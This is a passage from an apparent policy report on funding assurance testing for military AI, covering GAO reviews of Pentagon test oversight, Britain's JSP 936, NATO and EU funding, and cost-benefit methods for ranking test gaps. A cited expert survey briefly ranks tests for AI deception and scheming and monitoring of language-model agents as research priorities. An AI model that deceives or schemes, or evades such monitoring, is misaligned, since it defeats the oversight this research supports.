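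The services disagree. Air Force officials said the office already gets more data than it has the resources to analyse. The Navy said its budget already goes through 11 months of internal review. The office estimates that it collects data on only 70% to 80% of the services' technology projects, so it can miss a gap or miss work that already fills one.

The office has also not used all its influence. It maintains roadmaps for 14 critical technologies but has not told the services how much to invest in each. Eight of the roadmaps had detailed information on infrastructure, which GAO defined to include testing capabilities, and only three had it on the workforce. The department agreed to write guidance on the roadmaps and on investment levels, which it can do without a new law.

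GAO's evidence that the office has limited power is strong, because it comes from the law and from officials on both sides. It applies less directly to AI assurance, since none of GAO's examples concerns a missing test. TRMC can refuse to certify a service's test budget, so the problem should be smaller for test ranges. The problem is probably larger for research into new test methods, if the services treat that as ordinary research.

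Authority alone doesn't guarantee that the work gets done. CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete in April, according to Military Times. CDAO had recently moved under Michael's office, and its officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the restructuring. The department has since accepted GAO's recommendation on staffing, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

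Sometimes the department says outright that it lacks the money to close a known gap. GAO recommended that CDAO set a timeline for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce. In August 2024 the department replied that it would need additional funding to implement the recommendation in full, and by September 2025 it had given GAO no further information. The link to funding is unusually clear here, though the gap concerns everyone who works on AI, not only testers.

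### The case for fielding first

Pentagon leaders have serious reasons to accept some gaps in the evidence. They set out their position in a series of directives, beginning with Secretary of War Pete Hegseth's memorandum on buying weapons on 7 November 2025. The memorandum put the acquisition system on a "wartime footing", according to Covington's *From DAS to WAS* (2025), and made "speed to capability" the guiding principle (Lehrer, Sopcisak and colleagues, *War Secretary Announces Strategy Regarding Defense Acquisition Reform*, 2025). A leaked draft quoted by The Washington Times (2025) described speed as "the decisive factor in maintaining deterrence and warfighting advantage".

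The January 2026 AI strategy applies the same thinking. It promises an "AI-first" force, and its aims include removing bureaucratic barriers, experimenting more and quickly putting the most advanced AI to use. In June 2026 President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs all national security agencies to adopt AI faster.

One reason for speed is competition with China. Michael told a Senate hearing in May 2026 that the United States had a six-to-12-month lead in AI, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. A nine-month test campaign could use up most of that lead. But he was talking about AI models in general, and a better model helps in war only if it works in the field.

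Another is the risk of having nothing to field while testing continues. Hegseth wrote in *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (Department of War, 2025), a companion to the acquisition memorandum issued the same day, that credible deterrence requires the department to field new technology faster. An enemy may attack while the better system is still being tested, and soldiers have to work without it in the meantime. If officers watching video find 50% of launchers by themselves and the drone software would find 75%, the army misses five more launchers in a district of 20 until the software is fielded.

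How strong this argument is depends on which claim the army still has to test. Showing that the software beats the officers takes few trials. If it finds at least 20 launchers out of 30, testers can be 95% confident that its recall is above 50%, and software with a true recall of 75% would pass that test about 89% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that it marks fewer than 1% of ambulances as launchers takes 299 trials without a failure. The shorter test provides almost no evidence about the risk to ambulances, but an army could still reasonably field the software after it if something else protects them.

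Supporters of early fielding can also point out that people learn things from real use that they would not learn from any test. A drone in service will eventually meet some unfamiliar scenes that testers could not list in advance. The Pentagon's draft policy on developmental testing takes up this idea, calling for a "campaign of learning" over a system's whole life. Michael told senators that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons needed updating, partly because of what the department had learned in Iran.

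But the army learns from use only if somebody collects and studies the results. Some officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems, which is a problem for both this argument and the case for testing.

Finally, some reviews may add time without adding evidence, which is the reasoning behind the cuts to test oversight and test requirements in Hegseth's memorandum. Air Force test officials gave GAO an example that supports this reasoning, saying that testers had historically not shared their findings until the final report was signed, so developers lost time they could have spent on repairs. Sharing findings earlier would save that time without losing any evidence. Removing an independent check might also save time, but the dispute over DOT&E shows how hard it is to agree on which checks are redundant.

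Assurance is part of official policy as one of four pillars in the June 2026 memorandum, alongside adoption, adaptation and accountability, according to Lackey. But the White House's emergency request to Congress, sent 19 days later, included no dedicated money for carrying out the June directives, and so none for assurance. Agencies could still fund assurance from their existing budgets, where it would compete with other spending.

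### Does testing cause the delays?

Testing less to field systems sooner makes sense if testing causes the delay. GAO's December 2025 review is the most detailed evidence on whether it does. For the review, which began in August 2023, GAO compared the test policies of the department and the services with the practices of companies that develop complex products quickly. These companies involve testers early, test in repeated cycles and keep asking users for feedback. They also use digital twins, computer models kept up to date with data from the real product. GAO also interviewed officials, visited one test organisation in each military department and read the plans of the eight programmes.

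It found these practices mostly in the rules for software and urgent purchases. They were largely missing from the rules for the two routes that account for most spending on weapons. For example, the developmental testing policy includes testers in writing the acquisition strategy for software programmes and fast prototypes, but not for major weapons. Under the operational testing policy, testers should be involved in all cases. Both policies call for each programme to form its test team early, but neither specifies when, so a manager can involve testers late without breaking a clear rule.

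GAO accepts that weapons take too long. In June 2025 the department expected its major programmes to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from about 10 years in GAO's 2019 review. Programmes often blame problems found in testing for delays. GAO calls testing a "canary in the coal mine" because many of these programmes started with unrealistic plans, which testing revealed but did not cause.

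Suppose the drone programme's manager promises that within a year the software will find 75% of launchers in snow, although the developer has almost no footage of snow. In the winter trials it finds only 50%, and fixing it takes eight months. The schedule records this as a delay in the test phase, although the original promise caused it. Cancelling the trials would have kept the programme on schedule, but the army would have received software that misses half the launchers in snow. Testing the model on a little snowy footage in the second month would have revealed the problem while it was still easy to fix.

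The argument is convincing, but GAO bases it on earlier work. In this review, GAO did not compare how long programmes took with and without early testers, so readers cannot calculate from it how much time early testing would save. The eight programmes are also not a representative sample. GAO chose some of them because they seemed likely to use modern tools or test methods, which makes it more striking that none had implemented the practices in its testing.

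The programmes are mostly aircraft, ships and vehicles, so the findings apply only partly to AI. An AI tool bought as software falls under the better set of rules. A targeting aid inside a combat vehicle usually follows the vehicle's test plan and could be delayed along with it.

Despite their dispute, GAO and the Pentagon both want faster delivery, and GAO thinks Hegseth's memorandum echoes several of its recommended practices. GAO did not assess whether less oversight would help, because it had sent the Pentagon its draft months before the memorandum appeared. The Pentagon and the Navy complained that the draft unfairly blamed testing for delays. GAO replied that it had not meant to, and made clear in the final version that delays have several causes.

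The 13 recommendations would require programmes to consult testers on acquisition strategies, test in repeated cycles with digital models, and agree on how users will give feedback throughout. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

| Who would have to act | Recommendations | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and DOT&E | 3 | Partly agreed with all three |
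| Air Force | 3 | Agreed with all three, but said existing policy already covered much of two |
| Army | 3 | Agreed with all three |
| Navy | 3 | Partly agreed with two and rejected the one on user feedback |
| Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment | 1 | Agreed |

The Navy rejected the recommendation on user feedback because it already has a policy that programmes should work with fleet operators. GAO answered that the policy doesn't include a process for getting operators' views throughout testing.

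Several of the other responses depend on somebody else acting first. The department said its test policies could not require programmes to consult testers on acquisition strategies until the acquisition under secretary changed the acquisition policy. The Navy wanted to wait for the same change before revising its own rules. The acquisition under secretary has agreed to make the change, but the department's record on such promises is poor. In March 2022 GAO recommended that the same office adopt its practices for product development, including consulting early with everyone who has a stake in a programme. The department agreed then too, but by February 2025 it had not adopted the practices.

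## How other defence organisations look for the same gaps

GAO checks old recommendations and publishes what it finds, which is how outsiders know that the Pentagon was slow to keep its promises on testing. Other defence organisations probably have many of the same gaps but publish much less about them. We can compare them by asking who has to identify missing assurance work, what procedure they use, what the public gets to see, and whether anyone has set money aside.

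### The British rules

The United Kingdom has set out in writing who should look for gaps and how. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, applies to every British defence project that includes AI. In a cover note, the ministry describes the directive as an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Organisations that can't yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how they will comply. The ministry suggests they list the AI they use, develop or plan, and decide which of their existing checks are good enough.

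Each major organisation within the ministry must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Each year, that organisation's executive board sends the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, a statement of AI ethical assurance with evidence that auditors can check.

Suppose the British Army bought the drone software. Its testers would have to show that the software works throughout its operational design domain (the conditions it is designed for), including realistic edge cases. If that domain includes snow and nobody has tested the software over snow, the gap is obvious. The army can then pay for winter trials or remove snow from the approved domain. Removing snow is cheap and may be sensible, but the missing evidence then becomes a limit on use and no longer looks like a gap. An analyst should therefore compare the approved domain with where the army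 expects to fight.

The Ministry of Defence could also miss a gap because of how it rates risk. Each use of AI gets an ethical risk rating, which determines who must approve it, from managers in the organisation up to ministers. Staff base the rating on the risk that would remain if the safeguards worked as intended. For example, the army might rate the drone software as a moderate risk because officers review every proposal. Staff would then be assuming that tired officers notice false proposals, which is one of the claims that still need testing. The rules give special attention to AI used in attacks, but referral to the ministry's AI policy unit still seems to depend on the rating.

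The directive also lets a team argue that AI is no riskier than the people or technology it replaces. Showing this can take far fewer trials than showing that a system meets a strict limit on rare failures. The argument is reasonable for some systems, but Khlaaf and Myers West's objection to using human performance as a safety standard also applies.

After retraining, testers must check old behaviour as well as new. The amount of testing depends on the risk, but the ministry gives no sample sizes, so a British programme would have as much trouble estimating its testing costs as an American one. The ministry only recommends some practices that would produce useful evidence, such as collecting verification data separately from training data where possible and considering access to data and algorithms in contracts. A manager who is short of money could drop both without breaking a firm requirement.

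The Ministry of Defence warns that teams buying AI from outside may have to create extra assurance capacity if the supplier's evidence falls short. Its chapters on planning and assurance don't explain who would pay for that. But the ministry's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record that "Responsible AI is not free" and list technical assurance and skills among the things that budgets need to cover.

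### What the senior officers reported

The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the statements from its organisations. By then, 17 of these organisations had a senior officer for responsible AI. They ranged from the Army to the UK Hydrographic Office, which makes sea charts. The ministry judged its work on responsible AI to be at a formative stage.

The most significant problem across all the statements was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced staff. This is fairly good evidence of a capacity gap because so many organisations agree, though officials who want more staff have a reason to report a shortage. The summary is too general for a cost estimate, since it doesn't show how many people are missing, where, or with which skills. When the ministry issued JSP 936 in November 2024, it had no set competency profiles for AI-specific roles, and without them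 it is hard to count testers by skill.

The Ministry of Defence also writes that expanding its use of AI responsibly will take "sustained investment", but it gives no amount. It says the statements will help it decide where to invest. At the end of the summary, it promises to prioritise and carry out the report's recommendations, but the published version does not list them.

The statements also deal mainly with how organisations manage AI. The senior officers do not test or certify systems, and the ministry was assessing how mature each organisation's practices were. Richard and colleagues warn that evidence gathered without a claim can satisfy a process without informing anyone's judgement. An organisation could honestly report that it has a senior officer, a training course and a risk register even if nobody knows how often its drone software mistakes ambulances for launchers.

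A yearly statement may also be too slow. According to the UK government's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), the capabilities of AI models are doubling every four months. At that rate, they would double three times between statements.

### British research and guidance

The Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, Dstl, has published a short guide to assuring AI and autonomous systems, and helped develop a tool that prompts project teams to discuss ethical problems. The ministry refers readers to the guide and says assurance should prevent teams from using a system while it is still unsafe, and from holding back a valuable one for too long. Dstl's material may help a team notice a claim it would otherwise miss, but the team still has to find a range, footage and testers.

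In 2026 the Defence AI Centre, which leads on technical questions about AI, published a handbook for AI practitioners. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the handbook indicates how the ministry expects suppliers to provide evidence throughout a system's life. *AI in defence*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports that the centre's AI Model Arena went live in March that year. Judging by its name, the Arena compares models. That could help the army choose one for its drones, but testing the model alone wouldn't show how officers use it or what happens when the video link drops.

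JSP 936 is still difficult to apply. According to an automated summary in PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed its requirements in June 2026 and identified eight areas of difficulty, including the adequacy of evidence. They concluded that the directive needs better methods, more guidance and more capable organisations. Developing better methods probably means closing some knowledge gaps, while making organisations more capable is mostly a matter of capacity.

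The ministry could also hire outside assessors, but it may not find enough of them. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, a study by the British research centres CETaS and CSEP, covers obstacles to the supply of and demand for assurance services. If few companies can assess military AI, some of any new money will go into higher fees at first.

### Parliament and the auditors

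The House of Commons Defence Committee reported in January 2025 that it could form only a partial picture of how Britain's capacity for military AI compares with that of similar countries, because too little data is public. Simona Soare, who studies defence innovation at Lancaster University, told the inquiry that the plan for carrying out the Ministry of Defence's 2022 AI strategy was not public either. The ministry had told every part of defence to respond to the strategy within six months, but two and a half years later only the Army had published a full AI strategy of its own.

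The committee also found that responsibility for AI was spread too widely. A one-star officer ran the Defence AI Centre, which the committee took as a sign that the centre had limited influence, and some witnesses did not know whether it had premises. Like the Pentagon's research office, the centre may notice a gap but be unable to make the services pay to close it.

The ministry missed its target of having a cloud network for secret data by the end of 2022. A senior official said that one had been running on the ministry's own premises since early 2023, but did not explain how it would help AI development. Testers would need a network like this to run a model on classified footage.

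Computer Weekly reported that the committee wanted the ministry to assess whether its digital infrastructure was adequate, including computing power, secure cloud, data centres, semiconductors, quantum computing and frontier AI models. Such a gap analysis would be more useful to people who build AI than to those who test it, because the list does not mention test ranges, simulators or test data. The report also called for better data management and a stronger base of AI skills, according to Forces News' *Britain to pursue ethical approach with deployment of AI on the battlefield*.

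But the committee was more worried that the ministry was too slow. It said that JSP 936 gives detailed guidance on managing risk but hardly mentions pace. It recommended a fund within the existing procurement budget to turn successful prototypes into equipment in service. The fund would increase the need for testing, but the committee did not propose reserving any of the money for tests.

Britain also buys AI through processes designed for hardware. It has no separate route for buying software or AI, according to *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. JSP 936 requires teams to monitor an AI system's performance "at an appropriate rate", but CSIS finds that this requirement has not yet led to concrete contract terms. If the army's contract doesn't oblige the supplier to help with monitoring, the army may have to find the money for it later.

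The UK's National Audit Office assessed the Ministry of Defence's ten-year equipment plan every year from 2012 to 2023, according to its *Affordability of the MoD's investment plan*. In 2023 the ministry expected the planned projects to cost £16.9 billion more than the budget available. This is a funding gap in the strict sense, but it covers ships, aircraft and everything else in the plan, so it doesn't show whether AI testing is short of money, or by how much. Defence spending is due to rise from 2.3% of GDP to 2.6% by 2027 and 3.5% by 2035, which may narrow the overall gap without funding any more AI trials.

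The Ministry of Defence's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) covers the year to 31 March 2026. It belongs to a series with the Main Estimates, in which the government asks Parliament for money. But Britain seems to publish nothing like the Pentagon's R-2, so an outsider can't look up how much a particular test project would receive.

### NATO

NATO's members equip their own forces, so NATO buys little military AI itself and its plans concern common standards and shared facilities. In its revised AI strategy of July 2024, NATO called for testing arrangements across the alliance that would use test centres affiliated with DIANA, its accelerator for defence start-ups.

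A large network of centres may have little capacity for testing military AI, because a start-up's prototype usually needs less evidence than a targeting system about to enter service. An analyst could audit each centre as they would a US range.

In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence wrote that NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI. A common standard would help members find gaps, because it would give them all the same list of required evidence.

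Members may pay for the same work twice until they accept each other's evidence. When Britain uses AI from another country, its senior officer must be satisfied that the system meets British policy, and the system needs a British statement of assurance. If an ally had already tested the drone software over snow, the British Army could save money by reusing the results, but only if the ally shared them in enough detail. Courtney describes a similar problem between the US Navy and Air Force, even though both belong to the same department.

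### The European Union

The European Defence Fund, through which the EU supports joint defence research and development, publishes its priorities in an annual work programme. The European Commission adopts the programme after consulting the member states. The programme divides the money among calls for proposals on particular topics, and groups of companies and research institutes from several countries compete for grants. The fund can pay for testing and certification as well as research and design.

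An analyst can label each of the fund's topics the same way as a line in the US budget. A topic on methods for certifying AI would be labelled assurance, and one on autonomous drones would be labelled mixed. But member states pay for most European defence from their own budgets, so a count of the fund's topics would not give a total for Europe.

The EU has also created bigger and faster sources of money. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. SAFE offers €150 billion in defence loans. AGILE, a €115 million fund, aims to award grants within four months and get technology to the armed forces within one to three years, which would be faster than the ordinary US budget cycle. But AGILE is meant to speed up fielding, so it will add to the demand for testing, and its projects will need to budget for the extra tests.

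*Software-Defined Defence* is a white paper by researchers at fortiss, a research institute in Munich. They argue that the central engineering problem is that armed forces buy platforms over decades, while the software and AI inside them must change within days or hours. In their view, much of the solution already exists in civilian industries such as cars, manufacturing and energy, which have developed ways to test and update complex software. But there is no proof yet that these methods work against an enemy, on jammed networks or under defence certification.

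Sofia and colleagues therefore go through the capabilities one at a time and separate what civilian use has already validated from what nobody has yet shown in defence, which helps narrow down a research gap. For the drone software, carmakers' simulators might already cover fog and low sun, but they would have no reason to cover vehicles hidden under netting. An army that sorted its test problems this way could adapt existing tools to test for fog and spend its research money on the netting problem.

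The proposed work begins with tests under attack and a study of the relevant regulations in 2026 and 2027. Incremental certification and an open robustness benchmark would follow by 2029, and trials of people and machines working together in realistic operations by 2030. Incremental certification would reduce assurance costs most if it let testers reuse old evidence after an update.

The paper presents its authors' view, and they have an interest in it. They offer the fortiss institute as a technical partner and illustrate the capabilities largely with its research. An independent reviewer might find that fewer civilian methods transfer to defence, or that adapting them costs more than developing new ones.

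### What the comparison allows

China is the hardest case because its government announces total defence spending each year but publishes nothing like the Pentagon's program elements. Tender notices and articles by Chinese military researchers show some of what the armed forces buy and which technical problems worry them. An article in which researchers complain about poor test data could be evidence of a capacity gap, but not of a funding gap, because outsiders cannot see the budget and officials can keep sensitive purchases out of public notices. These sources cannot support confident claims that China tests its military AI either more or less carefully than the United States does.

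The table summarises the answers for the organisations that publish more.

| | Who looks for gaps | Procedure | What is public | Money set aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | A senior officer in each major organisation | Annual statements and risk ratings | The rules and a summary of the statements | No amount published |
| NATO | Mainly the members | A certification standard, in development in late 2024 | Strategy and general plans | Members pay for most of their own tests |
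| European Defence Fund | The Commission, with member states | Topics in an annual work programme | Topics and their budgets | By topic, often mixed with other work |
| United States | Mainly DOT&E, TRMC and the programmes | Lists of missing resources and budget reviews | Detailed budget requests, and DOT&E's reports until July 2026 | Separate lines for testing, none only for AI |

Britain has the clearest rule about who must look for gaps across all its military AI. The United States gives outsiders the best chance of finding the money, though it now publishes less about test results.

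These differences make it misleading to rank countries by the number of gaps that outsiders find. Suppose an American and a European army are each $4 million short for the same winter trials. The American army publishes a cost estimate of $10 million and a budget of $6 million for the trials, while the European one publishes only a total for all its equipment. An outsider can prove the American gap but not the European one. A ranking would mostly measure openness, and the country with the most detailed budget would look worst.

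When an official report doesn't mention a gap, that is evidence that the gap doesn't exist only if officials would have reported it had they found it. The British statements reported a shortage of staff, but they concentrated on how organisations manage AI, so they could easily have left out a shortage of snowy test ranges. An outsider can use the ministry's report to show that British defence lacks qualified AI staff. To show that the work is under-funded, they would also need an estimate of what those staff would cost and a budget line to compare it with, and the ministry seems to have published neither.

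## Ranking the gaps and making the case for money

A defence organisation that looks carefully for missing assurance work will usually find more than it can pay for. Britain's Ministry of Defence has promised to prioritise its recommendations on responsible AI, which means deciding which of them can wait. To make that decision openly, an analyst needs five estimates for each gap: the harm at stake, the number of systems affected, the chance that money would close the gap, the full cost of closing it, and how much of that cost the budget already covers. They combine into a rough figure:

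Benefit per extra dollar = (harm per system × number of systems × chance of closing the gap) / (full cost − money already budgeted)

Harm per system is an average that allows for the chance that nothing goes wrong. All the figures in this example are invented, and money is in millions of dollars.

| Gap | Harm per system | Systems | Chance that money closes it | Full cost | Already budgeted | Benefit per extra dollar |
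|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A team that attacks vision models | 4 | 12 | 70% | 12 | 3 | 3.7 |
| A simulator with realistic snow | 3 | 8 | 60% | 6 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Winter test flights for the drone software | 10 | 1 | 80% | 10 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Research on failures in unfamiliar scenes | 10 | 40 | 5% | 22 | 10 | 1.7 |

An army with $20 million could close, or try to close, the top three gaps for $19 million. If it ranked the gaps only by harm per system, the attack team would come third, behind the winter flights and the research.

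The ranking is less certain than its precise figures imply, because the research's 5% chance of success is a guess. At 2%, the research would return $0.70 per dollar and stay last, and at 15% it would return $5.00 and come first. An analyst should therefore publish a range for each gap and say which positions in the ranking depend on a guess. It may also be sensible to fund research from a separate budget, because knowledge gaps will nearly always rank below test flights if projects with more certain results score higher.

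The gaps also overlap. A good snow simulator would replace some of the winter flights, so the flights add less benefit once the army has bought the simulator. The analyst should recalculate the list after each choice.

Existing spending affects the ranking partly by reducing the amount still needed. It can also lower the estimated chance of success. If the army has already spent $10 million on the research and learned little, another $12 million is probably less likely to succeed than it first seemed.

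### What AI researchers would fund

Putting a dollar figure on harm is hard, so people often ask experts for scores instead. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, did this for research on AI reliability and security in *Expert Survey*. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 (about 10%) rated at least one area between December 2024 and March 2025. The respondents came from universities, companies and civil society.

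The survey covered 105 research areas, but each respondent rated only about five on average, in fields they knew. For each area, they rated their agreement with two statements from 1 to 5. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second, on tractability, was that about $10 million more over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25.

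| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of agents built on language models | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
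| Tests of cyber abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Six of the top ten areas concern better tests for dangerous abilities. Eight other areas scored high on importance but not on tractability. They include protecting the AI supply chain and working out how models reason internally, which O'Brien and colleagues think will need larger programmes over more years.

The exact order means very little. If one of the three people who rated the importance of the top area had given it a 3 instead of a 5, its score would have dropped to 18.4, below all the others in the table. O'Brien and colleagues describe the results as directional. They recruited mainly by inviting researchers who had written key papers in each area, so many respondents were probably rating fields in which they would like more funding. That may help explain why 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important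 and tractable.

A defence ministry has further reasons to be cautious about the survey. It concentrated on large language models, so it is of little use for assessing drone software that looks for launchers. It recruited respondents through research papers, which probably reached few people who run military trials. A strike on one ambulance would fall far below the survey's threshold for severe harm, though an army would consider it very serious. Respondents also did not rate current spending on each area, which is one of the five estimates a ranking needs.

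The survey's tractability question is still worth reusing, because to answer it experts must say what a particular sum would achieve by a particular date. The sum could be larger in defence, since ten million dollars is less than 0.3% of the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request for test technology. An area that seemed intractable to a charity might therefore be manageable for a government. A military version of the survey could ask test staff the same question, lower the threshold for harm, and add a question about current spending.

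The result on monitoring agents is probably the most relevant to the armed forces, and it had the most raters of the top five. O'Brien and colleagues also recommend paying for places to test several agents together, at a cost below $10 million.

### What a test is worth

For a single test, the analyst can estimate costs and savings directly. Suppose the army is considering a $3 million test in which a team tries to hide launchers from the drone software with paint and netting. There is a 10% chance that the software has a serious defect of this kind. If it does, the test has a 70% chance of finding it. Repairing the defect would cost $20 million before fielding and $120 million afterwards, so finding it early saves $100 million.

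Expected saving = 0.10 × 0.70 × $100 million = $7 million

Net gain = $7 million − $3 million = $4 million

The test pays for itself on average if the probability of a defect, p, is high enough that the saving covers the cost:

p × 0.70 × $100 million = $3 million

p = 4.3%

This break-even figure is often more useful than the net gain, because officials may never agree on whether the chance of a defect is 8% or 15%, but they can probably agree that it is above 4.3%.

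The next table changes one input at a time, again in millions of dollars.

| Change | Expected saving | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| The chance of a defect is 20% | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| The chance of a defect is 2% | 1.4 | −1.6 |
| The test finds only 30% of defects | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| A late repair costs $50 million | 2.1 | −0.9 |
| Another planned test would catch half of the same defects | 3.5 | 0.5 |

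People who argue for a test can easily forget the last row. The saving should include only defects that nobody else would have found in time.

The same method shows when to stop testing. If the software passes the first test, the chance that it has the defect falls from 10% to about 3.2%. A second $3 million test with the same chance of finding a remaining defect would save only about $2.3 million on average, so it would not be worth its price.

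The calculation leaves out deaths, so the result understates the test's value. If a hidden defect would kill three people on average before anyone repaired it, the test would prevent 0.21 deaths on average (0.10 × 0.70 × 3). Officials could convert that figure into money, but showing it beside the financial result is clearer because decision-makers can see both.

Delay reduces the value of a test. Suppose the test holds up the software for three months, and having the software in service is worth $1.5 million a month to the army. The delay costs $4.5 million and turns the net gain of $4 million into a loss of $0.5 million. Counting this cost is a fair way to include the case for fielding first, provided that the test actually causes a delay. A test that runs while engineers are still working on the radio link may not.

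The calculation also assumes that somebody eventually notices the defect and pays for the late repair. If nobody does, the army saves the $120 million but continues to miss launchers. The calculation leaves out false alarms, which may lead engineers to spend months looking for a fault that the software does not have.

The 10% is the hardest input to defend. An analyst could start from the share of similar systems in which past tests found a serious defect, then ask several testers for estimates. Budget reviewers will probably reject a figure chosen to make the test look worthwhile.

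### Writing a request that officials can fund

A budget official may be unable to act on a well-argued paper about a gap because it doesn't specify how much money should go where. A usable request names the need, the owner, the cost in each year, the correct type of money, the deliverable, and the consequence of refusal. The need should come from an assurance-case claim that nobody can yet support. The following example requests money for the attack team from the ranking, using invented figures.

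| Part | Request |
|---|---|
| Need | The Army plans to field 12 systems with vision models by the end of 2031. Their assurance cases claim that disguise will not fool the models. The test unit has bought mock targets for $3 million but has nobody who can design the attacks. |
| Owner | The commander of the test unit, who will sign each report |
| Cost by year | $3 million in each of fiscal 2029, 2030 and 2031, of which $2 million is for eight staff and $1 million for range time and computing |
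| Type of money | RDT&E, budget activity 6.6, with eight authorised positions |
| Deliverable | Reports on four systems a year, giving the share of attacks that worked and the time and cost of each attack |
| Consequence of refusal | The Army will have to field the systems without this evidence or restrict their use against an enemy who disguises vehicles. Half the money would cover the six systems that propose targets. |

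The money starts in fiscal 2029 because the budget cycle is slow, and the request includes positions so that the unit can hire. The last row is a smaller version of the request, so the official has an option besides approving or rejecting the full one.

Budget categories cause more trouble for AI than for most equipment because retraining can look like either development or maintenance. Gabe Camarillo, a former Army under secretary who now works for the contractor KBR, said the 2025 reconciliation money was easier to use because Congress did not divide it into "colors of money", according to ExecutiveGov's *Hurst*. Regular appropriations are divided this way, so a request for repeat tests after fielding may need one line for research and another for operations.

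Requests about knowledge gaps need a different kind of deliverable, because nobody can promise a theory of unfamiliar scenes by September 2031. A research team can promise to try a warning method on 20 kinds of scene that are new to the method and publish how often it fails. The official can use that failure rate to decide whether to pay for another year.

### Routes to the money

The best route depends on how soon the work must start and how long it will last.

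| Route | Who decides | When money could arrive | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme review | The service, then the Secretary's office and Congress | About two years | Something else in the five-year plan has to shrink |
| Unfunded priority list | A senior military leader, then Congress | The next fiscal year | Tests compete with ships and aircraft |
| Reprogramming | The department, with congressional committees for larger moves | Within months | Another line loses the money |
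| Congressional addition | The appropriations committees, then Congress | The next fiscal year | Congress may not repeat it |
| Reserved share | Congress or the Secretary | Every year | The amount does not depend on what each system needs |
| Legal limit on spending | Congress | Brings none by itself | Officials may do only the minimum |

The department's programme review is slow, but it can fund a plan for several years, which suits staffing and repeat tests. Leaders can also use it to change behaviour. The January 2026 AI memorandum, as Courtney describes it, orders the director of the Pentagon's cost assessment office to review exercises that make no meaningful use of AI, "for resourcing adjustment". The Secretary could similarly threaten the funding of AI programmes that enter the programme review without a funded test plan.

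Unfunded priority lists let military leaders tell Congress what they would buy with more money than the President requested. AI testing will get onto one only if a leader wants it more than alternatives such as another aircraft. The House and the Senate are both considering legislation on a list for the Defense Health Agency, which runs military medicine, so Congress could presumably ask DOT&E for one too. Outsiders can use an item on such a list as evidence that a senior leader wanted the work but ranked it below everything in the budget.

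Reprogramming is the quickest route and suits a funding gap such as four missing test flights. The money has to go to something more urgent than the work that loses it, and the department can't use this route for an item that Congress has refused.

Congress can also add money that nobody requested, but an addition for one purpose usually means a cut elsewhere. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $92.0 billion more than the discretionary request for priorities such as munitions, drones and missile defence, but its total is $25 million below the request. Defense Daily's *Senate Appropriators’ $1.07 Trillion Defense Bill Shifts $69 Billion From Reconciliation Request* reports that the bill cuts shipbuilding and research accounts to make room. Most test money is in the research accounts, so anyone who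 wins an addition for AI testing should check that the same bill has not cut funding for the range that would host the tests.

A reserved share would set aside a fixed percentage of AI spending for assurance. Its advantage is that testing would grow automatically with purchases. The Senate bill adds $3 billion for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. A 2% share of that would be $60 million. With the $54.6 billion in the group's original request, the same share would be about $1.1 billion. But 18 times as much money for drones doesn't necessarily require 18 times as much testing, because buying 10,000 more copies of a drone that has already passed its tests requires very little additional testing. A fixed share also provides as much assurance money per dollar spent on a logistics tool as on a targeting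 aid, unless somebody can move the money between them.

Congress can also withhold part of a budget until officials take a specified action. This adds no money, so it works best when an office has the means to close a gap but keeps putting it off.

Reconciliation is another possible source of money, but a poor one for most assurance work. The department committed $148.5 billion of the $152.4 billion from the 2025 law before fiscal 2026 ended, ExecutiveGov reports, so officials can commit such money quickly. But House appropriators called the plan to rely on it again "risky and uncoordinated", and argued that recurring needs belong in annual appropriations. The Senate Appropriations Committee also wants steady increases for its priorities because it says "one-time infusions of cash" are not enough. One-time money could build a closed network for testing AI agents, but it would be a bad way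 to pay the people who run it, because they need salaries every year.

### The fiscal 2027 authorization bills

The fiscal 2027 authorization bills would change several rules that affect funding for testing. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 4 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The provisions described here come from the texts the House and Senate committees formally reported on 15 June.

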